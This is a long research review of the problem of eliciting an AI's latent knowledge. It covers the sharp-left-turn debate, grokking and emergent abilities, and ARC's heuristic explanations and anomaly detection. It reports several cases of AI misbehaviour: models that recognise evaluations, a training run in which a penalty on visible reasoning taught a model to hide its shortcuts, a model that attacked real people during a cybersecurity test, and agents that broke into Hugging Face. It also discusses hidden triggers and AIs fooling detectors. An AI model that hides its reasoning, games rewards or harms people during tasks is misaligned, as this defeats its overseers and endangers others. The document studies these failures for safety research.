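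He imagined a company, OpenMind, that trains an AI in games and simulations. The AI learns to follow instructions in English, to let operators remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy. After the turn, the AI's skills keep improving in new situations, but it stops behaving well. On this view, early measurements of alignment will keep improving and will mislead people.

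That makes the argument hard to test. Soares acknowledged this, calling it an inconvenient property of his model that sceptics would probably stay sceptical until it was too late. He said that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AI systems that passed certain capability levels without a sharp left turn. But he couldn't say in advance what those levels were, so it is unclear how much the progress since 2022 should count against his argument.

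The argument also needs some adjustment before it applies to ontology. The pull towards accurate thinking should improve the vault AI's knowledge of where the diamond is, but it doesn't constrain how the AI uses that knowledge or whether a reporter passes it on.

Much of the support for a sharp left turn comes from an analogy with human evolution, which Quintin Pope disputes in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*. He argues that the leap in human capabilities had causes specific to evolution. Evolution changes genes, and each generation of animals has to learn about the world almost from scratch. Once humans could teach their children what they knew, knowledge built up far faster than genes could change. Gradient descent directly changes what a network knows, so AI has no comparable loss of learning to make up all at once.

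Pope's reply is convincing for a single network in training, but less so for agents that keep notes and share them with other agents, because their knowledge can build up outside gradient descent, much as human knowledge did through culture.

Other critics argue the reverse of Soares's claim, that alignment generalises *further* than capabilities, for instance because recognising a good outcome is easier than bringing one about. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes traces part of this disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people supervise an AI. People have a chance to correct each new idea if they see it before the AI acts on it, but not if the AI learns and acts alone. Byrnes ended up mostly pessimistic.

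### Do networks change suddenly?

Small networks sometimes change very suddenly, at least in their behaviour. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on arithmetic tables, such as division modulo 97. One network got nearly every training example right within 1,000 steps. It showed little sign of generalising to other examples until about 100,000 steps, and took nearly a million to get almost all of them right. The researchers called this delayed success *grokking*.

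Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what was happening inside such a network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Theirs learned to add modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 of them. It came to represent each number $n$ by an angle $\omega n$, where $\omega = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$. It stored the sine and cosine of the angle, and combined two numbers using identities such as

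$$\cos\omega(a+b) = \cos\omega a\,\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\,\sin\omega b$$

It then scored each possible answer $c$ by adding up terms proportional to $\cos\omega(a+b-c)$ over a few values of $k$. The total is highest for the correct answer.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the network's method, they could go back and measure how much of it was present at each stage of training. It grew steadily between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the network's performance on new examples stayed poor. Performance improved suddenly afterwards, when the network lost its memorised answers. So the abrupt change in behaviour followed a gradual change in the representation.

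This supports Christiano's hope that researchers can find early signs of a change. But Nanda and colleagues knew what to measure only because they had already reverse-engineered the trained network. Researchers watching an unfamiliar change would not have that analysis to guide them.

Larger models show some sudden changes too. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied parts of language models that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it before will follow it again. These parts formed within a short period early in training. In that period, the models also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and a bump appeared in the curve of their prediction errors.

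A separate dispute concerns jumps between models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a correct answer has ten digits and a model gets each digit right with probability $p$. If only a perfect answer counts, the score is $p^{10}$:

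| Each digit right | 50% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer right | 0.1% | 11% | 35% | 90% |

When an answer is marked correct only if every digit is right, steady improvement on individual digits looks like a sudden jump in accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

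Later work suggests that scoring isn't the whole explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du, Aohan Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their general prediction error fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave credit for partial progress. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random seeds. On some tasks the copies split into a group that did well and a group that did badly, and larger models were more likely to do well.

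That result matters for the typical-case standard, which concerns the distribution $D$ of models that training produces. $D$ can shift smoothly while the individual models developers build jump from one kind to the other. Developers seldom train many copies of their largest model, so they may see only the jump.

The dispute over scoring also matters less for safety than it may seem. A smoother measure can reveal progress that an all-or-nothing measure hides, but people have to think of it beforehand, and what they care about may itself be all-or-nothing, such as whether a reporter detects the theft. None of these experiments tested whether a network's human concepts survived the change. They show that networks can reorganise abruptly, or without anyone noticing at first, but not how often either will happen to a concept such as "the diamond is in the room".

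### Can people see a change while it happens?

Christiano suggested in 2022 that researchers could test whether an AI can distinguish evaluations from real use. By late 2026 they had an answer for some leading models. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In the accompanying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that many properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

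A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting any differently, so Anthropic's audit looked for internal signs that this awareness had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the audit found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed behaviour, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

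Google has described a case in which training made a problem harder to see. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning in one training run. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety report on the details. The run was small and not part of any released model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while shortcut-associated features of the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

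This could be misleading. For example, suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and the 26% rise applies to the shortcuts themselves.

| | Mentioned | Unmentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 888 | 112 | 1,000 |
| End of training | 801 | 459 | 1,260 |

Someone who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would think the problem had shrunk by 10%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty on its reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

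Both findings are about concealment, not ontology. A model that takes a shortcut without saying so may understand the shortcut the way people do, and a model that suspects it is being tested may have ordinary concepts of diamonds and thieves. The 96% and 36.4% figures therefore don't measure how often concepts drift.

A problem with measurement does carry over. Typical-case claims rely on tests that resemble real use, but a model that detects tests can behave differently in them, which makes them unrepresentative. If developers train a system against the sign they use to detect a mismatch, they may remove the sign without fixing the mismatch. In the example above, a penalty on wrong answers would not change $w$ if no wrong answers were detected. A penalty on an imperfect measurement of $w$ could train the reporter to rely on appearances in ways the measurement misses.

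An incident from July 2026 comes closer to ontology. During a cybersecurity evaluation by AISI, an earlier model, Mythos 5, attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said the attack would harm real people when the researchers asked it directly.

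The model could therefore apply the concept "real person" correctly when answering a question while its actions depended on something else. This might be a simple failure to use what it knew, or an excuse, and it needn't involve an unfamiliar concept. But it shows that checking a model's answers is a poor way to find out which concepts guide its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies.

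Researchers are also trying to track changes during training instead of testing only the finished model. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures in RL make a given trait more common. This could give earlier warning than a final test. But researchers need a way to detect the trait, and a drifting concept may have no name and no visible effect on behaviour.

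### How much time would there be?

People can correct a visible change only if they have time to diagnose it, find a repair and check that it works. Evidence about the pace of AI progress is mixed.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration of AI research and development. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. But according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind later said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

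The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts for advanced AI much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). Everyone who wrote the update thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab.

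Google's index deserves more weight than the AI Futures Project's dates as a description of the recent past, because the index is a measurement and the dates are forecasts. But it is evidence only that capability has risen gradually at one company. Capability could rise steadily while a system's concepts change suddenly, or change slowly without anyone noticing. Even steady progress may leave little time to correct a mismatch if the remaining distance is short.

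People could also gain time by slowing down. In 2022, Christiano expected concern about AI to delay development by three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in a typical scenario that ended badly. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he expected that even a successful effort to gain time would probably yield months or years, not decades. He thought a four-year delay was less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of danger. For comparison, ARC posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge five years ago, in December 2021.

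Christiano estimated a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control would break down before AI became broadly superhuman. In the other 70–80% of cases, the methods could work in principle, but developers might still apply them too poorly to prevent a disaster.

He also thought the breakdown might not teach researchers much. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Christiano wrote that "nothing interesting or conceptually surprising needs to change" between a model that does this to get reward and one that would try to take over the US government. Developers would only have to scale similar behaviour up to smarter models.

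The remark is about behaviour, and "conceptually" refers to researchers' understanding, not to the concepts inside the model, so it is no evidence that ontologies will stay the same as AI improves. It does suggest that a disaster may not require the unforeseeable shift Alfour describes, since one could come from more of what researchers have already seen. But Christiano did not conclude that researchers could safely wait and correct mistakes as they appeared. If future failures resemble today's, people already have most of what they need to start thinking about a replacement for existing methods, and they will have less time and attention for it once those methods begin to fail.

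## Can heuristic explanations stand between proof and testing?

Since its report on ELK, ARC has been looking for something between proof and testing. A proof that a network never misbehaves would meet the worst-case standard, but proofs about large networks look out of reach. Testing is practical, but it reveals little about failures too rare to appear in the tests. ARC's candidate to replace existing methods is the *heuristic explanation*, a structural account of why a network behaves as it does. It should be precise enough for an algorithm to use it to make predictions, but it falls short of a proof.

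### Three ways to estimate a rare failure

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) uses an example to show how useful it could be to understand a network's structure when estimating how often the network causes a catastrophe. In the example, the network's output is catastrophic only when three conditions hold at once, and each condition holds for one input in a million.

We could run the network on random inputs and count the catastrophes. If the three conditions are independent, they all hold about once in $10^{18}$ runs, so we would need roughly that many runs to see one.

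We could also try to prove an upper limit on how often all three conditions hold at once. But if we can prove only how often each one holds, we can't get that limit below one in a million, because we haven't ruled out that the three always occur together.

A heuristic explanation would identify the parts of the network that compute the three conditions and show that they depend on unrelated features of the input. We could then multiply the three probabilities. Measuring each one takes about a million runs, or 3 million in all. (This is a bare minimum, since a million runs turn up only one case of each condition on average. Knowing each probability to within about 10% takes 100 million runs per condition, but counting catastrophes that accurately would take $10^{20}$.)

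This shortcut is only as reliable as the explanation. If the explanation misses a part of the network that makes the conditions hold at the same time, catastrophes happen once in a million runs, which is a trillion times as often as we estimated.

Such rare failures matter because a distribution shift can make them common. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on some newspaper articles, but a capable model might notice that other details don't fit. With a good way to estimate small probabilities, the testers could randomise the president's name and other details, then estimate how likely all of the model's checks were to pass at once, without having to make even one convincing forgery.

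Proofs about trained networks are hard because a proof has to rule out each possible interaction or assume the worst about it, even if nobody has a reason to expect that interaction. Worst-case assumptions about one layer then compound in the next. Checking every input is infeasible, since even 100 yes-or-no inputs have about $10^{30}$ combinations. The AI-written proofs of 2026 don't change this much, because they concern statements that fit in a few lines, whereas a statement about a trained network includes all of its parameters.

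### Independence, coincidence and surprise

Heuristic explanations start from the *presumption of independence*. We treat two things as unconnected until we learn of a connection, and then we correct our estimate.

ARC gives a small example. A circuit has three inputs, each a fair coin flip, and outputs 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1 and $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 1. Each pair is 1 a quarter of the time, so presuming independence gives an average output of $1/16$. But the pairs share $x_2$, and this connection adds a covariance of $1/16$:

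$$E[XY] = E[X]\,E[Y] + \mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) = \tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac{1}{16} = \tfrac{1}{8}$$

The corrected answer is exact, and we got it without running the circuit, just by including the shared input in the explanation.

The *no-coincidence principle*, a term from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, holds that whenever a simple estimate is badly wrong, there is a structural reason. For example, a reversible circuit on three bits rearranges the eight possible inputs. If a long random circuit behaves like a random shuffle, it leaves every input in place with probability $1/8!$, or 1 in 40,320. Anyone who found such a circuit would look for a reason, perhaps that its second half undoes its first.

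ARC also believes that the reason is never much longer than the thing it explains. A researcher who had recently left ARC doubted this in 2025. For instance, ARC had found no simple argument for the Hadamard conjecture, though mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true. The conjecture says that square tables of +1s and −1s with mutually perpendicular rows exist for every size divisible by four.

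*Surprise accounting* scores an explanation by adding the surprise that remains once we accept it to the surprise of the explanation itself, both in bits. Suppose a circuit with five inputs outputs 1 on all 32 combinations. If each output were a coin flip, this would be 32 bits of surprise. Now suppose we notice that the last gate outputs 1 when either of its two wires is 1, and that one wire always carries the opposite of the other. If one randomly wired circuit in 64 has this feature, the explanation itself has 6 bits of surprise, and no other surprise remains. Listing the 32 outputs would also leave no other surprise, but the list itself has 32 bits.

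Hilton thought this approach had made some progress but found it hard to say why an explanation should meet those particular conditions. ARC now judges an explanation by the estimates it makes possible.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, ARC stated its new target as the *matching sampling principle*. Let $f_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a network with parameters $\theta$, where $c$ is a known context and $x$ is random. In chess, $c$ could be a position and $x$ the random choices that two programs make in the rest of the game. We want the average output over $x$, such as one program's chance of winning.

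The principle holds that for every architecture there is an estimator $G$ such that, for every $\theta$, there is an explanation $\pi$ no more than a constant factor longer than $\theta$. At every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, the estimator must then meet three conditions:

1. It runs in time $O\!\left(\mathrm{Time}(f_\theta)/\varepsilon^2\right)$.
2. Its error, averaged over random contexts, satisfies
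$$E_c\!\left[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - E_x[f_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\, E_c\!\left[\mathrm{Var}_x\, f_\theta(c,x)\right]$$
3. It is mechanistic.

With a tolerance of 0.01, the estimator can take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network and must be as accurate as the average of 10,000 sampled outputs. The contexts prevent cheating, since $\pi$ could simply contain the answer if there were only one question.

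ARC has not formally defined "mechanistic", and the principle depends on that term because ordinary sampling already meets the other conditions. Loosely, a mechanistic estimator never assumes that behaviour it hasn't examined resembles behaviour it has. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs, and a simple argument puts its average output at 0. An estimator runs the network on 100 of the inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would keep the estimate of 0 for the other 924 inputs and answer $100/1{,}024$, or about 0.1, unless its explanation gave a reason to expect 1s elsewhere. Hilton reports that ARC's researchers can classify most cases with confidence, but an outsider still can't prove or refute the principle as stated.

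ARC argues for the principle on the grounds that sampling is a blind search, and a search that uses a network's structure should do no worse. Suppose a circuit with 100 yes-or-no inputs should output 1 half the time but does so only 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. The cause may be that parts of the circuit share inputs, and $\pi$ can include that fact. Or it may be that only ten of the inputs matter, and by chance the circuit outputs 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. In that case $\pi$ identifies the ten inputs, and the estimator checks the combinations. If it has time for only 512 of them, it can treat the rest as evenly split. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples.

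Matching sampling would not be enough to solve the problem of rare failures. If a catastrophe has a probability of $10^{-18}$ and the estimator gets as much time as a million runs take, the principle allows a typical error of $10^{-12}$, which is a million times the right answer. An estimator that output zero would pass. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network, including those with no useful structure, will do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of it.

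### Every network, or the networks that training produces?

The principle as stated is a worst-case claim because it covers every setting of the parameters. But it only asserts that a good explanation exists, without giving a way to find it. ARC therefore has another form of the principle, called "train and explain". A training algorithm turns a random seed $s$ into parameters. An explaining algorithm takes the same seed, follows the training run, and builds up the explanation $\pi$ as the network learns.

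| | Main form | "Train and explain" |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Any, including the worst | Those that a training run produces |
| Explanation | Must exist | An algorithm must find it in about the time training takes |
| Error | Average over contexts | Average over contexts and random seeds |

Because this form averages error over seeds, it is close to the typical-case standard. Suppose most training runs produce a network that fails on 1% of inputs, while one seed in a million produces a network that fails on half of them. If an estimator is given as much time as 10,000 runs of the network, the principle allows a mean squared error of about $10^{-6}$. An estimator that put every network's failure rate at 1% would have a mean squared error of about $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$, so it could satisfy the principle without detecting the dangerous network.

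"Train and explain" is supposed to hold for every training algorithm, regardless of what today's networks usually learn. This makes it stricter than the typical-case claims that rest on experiments. If finding the explanation takes as long as training the network, training costs developers twice as much, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

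ARC's plan begins by defining catastrophe with a detector $C$, which outputs 1 if the network's output looks catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Developers search for kinds of input on which catastrophes are likely, estimate the probability of catastrophe, and train the network to reduce it. But a network smarter than the detector could fool it, just as the AI in the SmartVault could fool the camera.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* was ARC's answer to this, and so to ELK. Developers would make the detector good enough that the AI could fool it only by deliberately working out how. They would then find an explanation of why outputs look safe in training. A second detector, $A$, would output 1 whenever an output looks safe for a different reason. Training would minimise the average of

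$$\max\{C(f(x)),\, A(x)\}$$

so that an output would have to look safe *for the usual reason*.

When the footage of the vault shows a diamond, the usual reason is that a diamond is on the pedestal and light from it reaches the camera. If the AI feeds the camera a false picture, the footage looks the same but has a different cause. An anomaly detector could flag the difference without finding out which of the AI's variables correspond to "diamond". The method's great advantage for ontology mismatch is that it needs no translation between the AI's concepts and ours, only a way to tell whether the usual mechanism or a different one produced the result.

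It is hard to decide what counts as the same reason. If a new kind of lock foils a burglary, the diamond is safe for a reason that never arose in training, and the detector may raise a false alarm. Failing to flag tampering is a worse mistake. The researcher who left ARC pointed out that people often explain events by somebody's goals. For example, we expect food on a shop's shelves because competent staff have the job of putting it there. The footage could likewise be explained by a competent AI trying to make the camera show a diamond. That explanation holds both when the AI guards the diamond and when it tampers with the camera, so the tampering wouldn't look anomalous.

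In June 2026, Michael Winer of ARC wrote that nobody had managed to turn anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone provide serious evidence for it. Winer could not say how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could. Some colleagues remained optimistic, but the idea was mostly on hold while ARC worked on explaining why networks perform well.

Christiano thinks good estimates could solve much of the problem without it. In the discussion below *Returning to ARC*, he says an estimator would never report that an AI was trying to take over. But people could use it to estimate how likely it was that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident, and that probability should jump when an attempt began. This fails if the AI can also deceive the investigators. People would then need to refer to the diamond itself, which Christiano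 would like to define as whatever causes certain regularities in what we observe. He says his ideas about this are far from complete.

### What can ARC's methods estimate so far?

Hilton and Gabriel Wu began with small language models of one to four layers. They fed each model random text and asked how often a particular word, such as "tree", would be its top prediction. They chose words with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each method about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model would take. They ran the models about a billion times to find the true probabilities.

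Their best method based on the network's internals split the last layer's activations into two parts and presumed that the parts were independent. They could then combine every first part with every second part, which turned 100,000 samples into 10 billion artificial ones. They used a sorting trick to avoid checking these one by one. This method beat ordinary sampling, but Hilton reports that two versions of *importance sampling* did even better. Importance sampling deliberately draws inputs that make the rare event more likely, then corrects the estimate to account for this. It doesn't require an explanation of the network.

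ARC then turned to simpler problems in which the numbers are random, so there is no learned structure to find. One is to estimate how often a random direction falls on the right side of several random planes at once, which is also the probability that every neuron in a one-layer network is active. With two perpendicular planes the answer is $1/4$, as independence suggests, but if the vectors defining them are 60 degrees apart it is $1/3$. ARC's method adds one plane at a time and keeps a simplified formula for the result so far. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the idea to counting the solutions of random logic puzzles and to estimating the permanent of a random matrix. The methods roughly match or beat sampling on all of these problems except permanents.

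The strongest result concerns *multilayer perceptrons*, networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and applies a simple function to each result. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of one such network, with random weights, over random inputs without running it on any of them. They start with the known distribution of the inputs and calculate summary statistics called *cumulants* for each layer from those of the layer before. The simplest cumulants are averages and covariances, and higher-order ones describe connections among three or more neurons that the covariances don't capture. The method ignores cumulants above some order $K$, much as we at first ignored the shared input in the three-coin circuit.

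For a network of fixed depth and width $n$, Wu and colleagues prove that their method needs time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, provided that the required accuracy is high enough. Sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. (The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments mostly used the standard ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.)

In networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions had about a thousandth of sampling's squared error for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, their error was 10 to 100 times smaller than sampling's, and with eight, they did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows in proportion to $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers and $n$ is the width. If so, doubling the depth multiplies the error by 16 when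 $K = 4$, and widening the network reduces it.

The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer to register only unusually high values, and compared their method with about 5,700 sampled runs. Its relative error was below 30% for events with a probability of around two in a million, which so few samples would almost always miss. It continued to beat every alternative until the probability fell to around two in 100 million.

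This is good evidence that deduction can beat sampling at the task where ARC most needs it to. But random weights are the easiest case for a method that presumes independence, because no training has made them work together. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this is because the accuracy guarantees don't hold once training has changed the weights.

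Trained networks are much harder. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training had changed only the final weights. Training can make complicated connections among many neurons matter more than simple ones, so discarding the higher cumulants is no longer safe. ARC's plan was to record the important connections in $\pi$ during training, but it still lacked an efficient way to add up their effects. In August 2026, Christiano wrote that ARC couldn't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. He said it would be a huge milestone to explain the networks in AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny networks (one has 432 parameters) trained on simple tasks.

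ARC has also asked outsiders for help with random networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a contest to estimate the average outputs of networks 256 neurons wide, initially with eight hidden layers, the depth at which ARC's own methods struggle. AIcrowd, which ran the contest with ARC, limited computation to the equivalent of about 33,000 ordinary runs and allowed any method, including sampling. The networks later had 32 layers, according to *predicting a network without running* by the entrant jamesrahenry, which also describes more than $150,000 in prizes over two phases. ARC expects the winning methods to avoid sampling, but even a perfect solution would cover only untrained networks.

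### Can anyone find the explanation?

Analysing a finished network's weights might not reveal its structure. Most cryptographers believe *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible, which means rewriting a program so that no efficient analysis of its code can reveal more than its inputs and outputs do. According to ARC, if somebody used this method to hide a routine for stealing the diamond in a network's weights, analysing the weights would be hopeless in the worst case.

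This is the main reason for watching the training run. Whatever the network learned would go into the explanation at the time, before anything could hide it. The same idea offers a reply to the counterexample that "gradient descent is more efficient than science". If the vault's AI discovered some property of transistors that nobody understands, the estimator would acquire the same knowledge and could use it to estimate the chance of a theft. People wouldn't have to understand the discovery or the explanation.

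But ARC doesn't yet know what form the explanation should take. Winer's best guess is that it would be a kind of compressed description of the network, or a series of them ranging from short, slow programs to longer, faster ones. He says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

The estimator may also have to accept the explanation without checking it. Suppose a training algorithm tries many random networks and keeps one that happens to fail unusually often. The explaining algorithm can record that this happened but can't give a short proof of it. ARC calculates that checking such reports could multiply the estimator's running time by the size of $\theta$, which is a trillion for the largest networks. ARC would rather rely on observing the whole training run, so a company that had already trained its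 base model might have to retrain it.

In 2025, the former ARC researcher raised another difficulty with deciding what deserves an explanation. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. An algorithm that looked for the deepest explanation could end up rediscovering Newton's laws without ever finding why the model behaves well in tests. The researcher thought ARC's full plan had about zero chance of success.

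Christiano answered in 2026 that ARC had changed its plan. ARC now wants the explanation to record whatever structure training puts into the network, and no longer looks for explanations of particular facts. The estimator handles the remaining unstructured detail, covering more of it when given more time. This makes clear what to explain, but as Christiano acknowledges, it also makes the plan look much more ambitious.

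### Facts that have no explanation inside the network

A language model that reads "Barack" will probably predict "Obama". The reason lies in American history, and no analysis of the network could derive it. But if ARC accepts this as a brute fact about the data, it needs a reason not to accept "the model behaves well when asked to" in the same way, since accepting that would defeat the purpose of seeking an explanation.

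ARC used to think it might have to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as a queen being worth nine pawns, but Christiano says it has abandoned this view. An explanation of a chess program should derive how much losing a queen reduces the program's chance of winning. Only facts about the outside world may come from observation, and ARC prefers the simplest set of such facts from which it can derive the network's performance. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so it shouldn't qualify.

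ARC argues that we can learn about the world from samples despite the rule against trusting them, because training may have shaped a network to fool us, but nothing has shaped nature to do so. For example, suppose a sensor's readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown average, and a network fails when a reading exceeds 4. After 100 readings that average 0, we know the true average to within about 0.1. We can then estimate the chance of failure at between about 2 and 5 in 100,000, even though the 100 readings would almost certainly include no failure.

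The calculation depends on the bell curve being accurate far from the readings we have seen. In the language-model experiments, Hilton and Wu found that a bell curve fitted to typical activations was a poor description of the extreme activations, which are the ones that matter for rare failures.

A mathematician who reviewed ARC's plans in 2026 criticized the distinction between networks and nature. More and more of the text that AI systems read comes from other AI systems, so training has shaped much of the data as well as the networks. ARC makes an exception for deliberately poisoned data, but this problem can arise without poisoning.

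A further problem is that an AI could wait to misbehave until it sees a rare trigger, such as the prime factors of a 2,048-bit number that nobody can factorise. Testers can't produce such an input, and the chance of a random input containing the factors is so small that any error in estimating how often the AI misbehaves would be larger. ARC wants developers to be able to describe such inputs without producing them, for example as "documents that contain the factors of this number", and to estimate what the AI would do on them. ARC hasn't shown how to do this for a trained network.

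### Christiano's two bets

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. *Returning to ARC* says ARC's plan rests on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. The second, much riskier bet is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and have reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated patterns, and ARC hopes it can find their explanations too. Christiano puts the chance of this below 50%.

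Some readers of the post doubted that finding heuristic explanations would help. One argued that alignment is a relation between an AI, the people it serves and their circumstances, so even a complete account of the AI's computation can't show whether it did what they wanted. This seems right about hard questions of intent, but it has less force against narrow ELK, which only requires an honest answer about whether the diamond is there. Another reader asked why an AI that had learned to game behavioural tests wouldn't also learn to game the explanations. Christiano replied that an AI can pass a behavioural test by acting well during training, whatever it would do later, while a good explanation would capture the reasoning that leads it to act differently later.

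Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. These goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to make this work with real-world data, and to answer questions that sampling can't. Christiano thinks ARC's work over the next few years might lower the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%, and that few other projects offer as large a reduction. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

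## Which standard fits a problem with few chances to correct mistakes?

Christiano thinks ARC's plan is more likely to fail than succeed, so developers may have to decide whether a method that meets only the typical-case standard is good enough. The answer depends partly on the reason for planning for the worst case. People give several reasons, which lead to different conclusions about ontology.

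### Reasons to assume the worst

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gave reasons for worst-case thinking in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). One is that you may face an adversary. Suppose an unaligned AI proposes actions, and ten clever people check them for hidden dangers. Even if very few actions are harmful in ways that are hard to spot, the AI will probably find one because it is looking for one.

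Another reason to use worst-case reasoning is that most of the possibilities may be bad, even if nobody is steering towards them. Shlegeris's example is Hubinger and colleagues' version of the counting argument for scheming. This reason depends on proportions, because if half of the models that training might find were aligned, developers would have a 50% chance of getting one.

Shlegeris had recently confused these two reasons himself, and the difference matters for ontology. Gradient descent doesn't search for world models that people will fail to translate. If such a model turns up in only one training run in a million, developers will probably never train it. So the typical-case standard is right that the frequency of such models matters when the question is which world model training will produce.

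A misaligned model that is already running may look for plans that its reporter misjudges. Even a search with no hostile intent can find such plans. Suppose the SmartVault's reporter wrongly reports that the diamond is safe for one plan in a million. Picking a plan at random will almost never expose the error. But a search through 10 million plans has a 99.995% chance of including at least one misjudged plan, and it will choose one if its footage looks better than that of the plans that really keep the diamond safe.

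Developers can cause a milder version of this problem when they choose which models to keep. Suppose 1% of training runs produce a human simulator and the rest produce a direct translator, and developers test the models against labels that are sometimes wrong. Every human simulator passes, but only a tenth of the direct translators do, because they contradict the wrong labels. About 9% of the models that pass are then human simulators. A typical-case claim therefore has to be about the models that developers release.

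Shlegeris's remaining reasons concern where to direct effort. Eavesdroppers rarely read every message, but cryptographers assume they do because a method that works under that assumption also works in easier conditions. ARC prefers to reason about the worst case partly for this reason, which does not require bad world models to be likely.

Effort may also matter most in certain scenarios. Suppose the chance of success is

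$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}$$

where $a$ is progress on alignment and $d$ is the difficulty of the problem. A little extra progress raises $P$ in proportion to $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 when success and failure are equally likely and about 0.01 when the chance of success is 1% or 99%. The same work is therefore worth about 25 times as much in the evenly balanced scenario.

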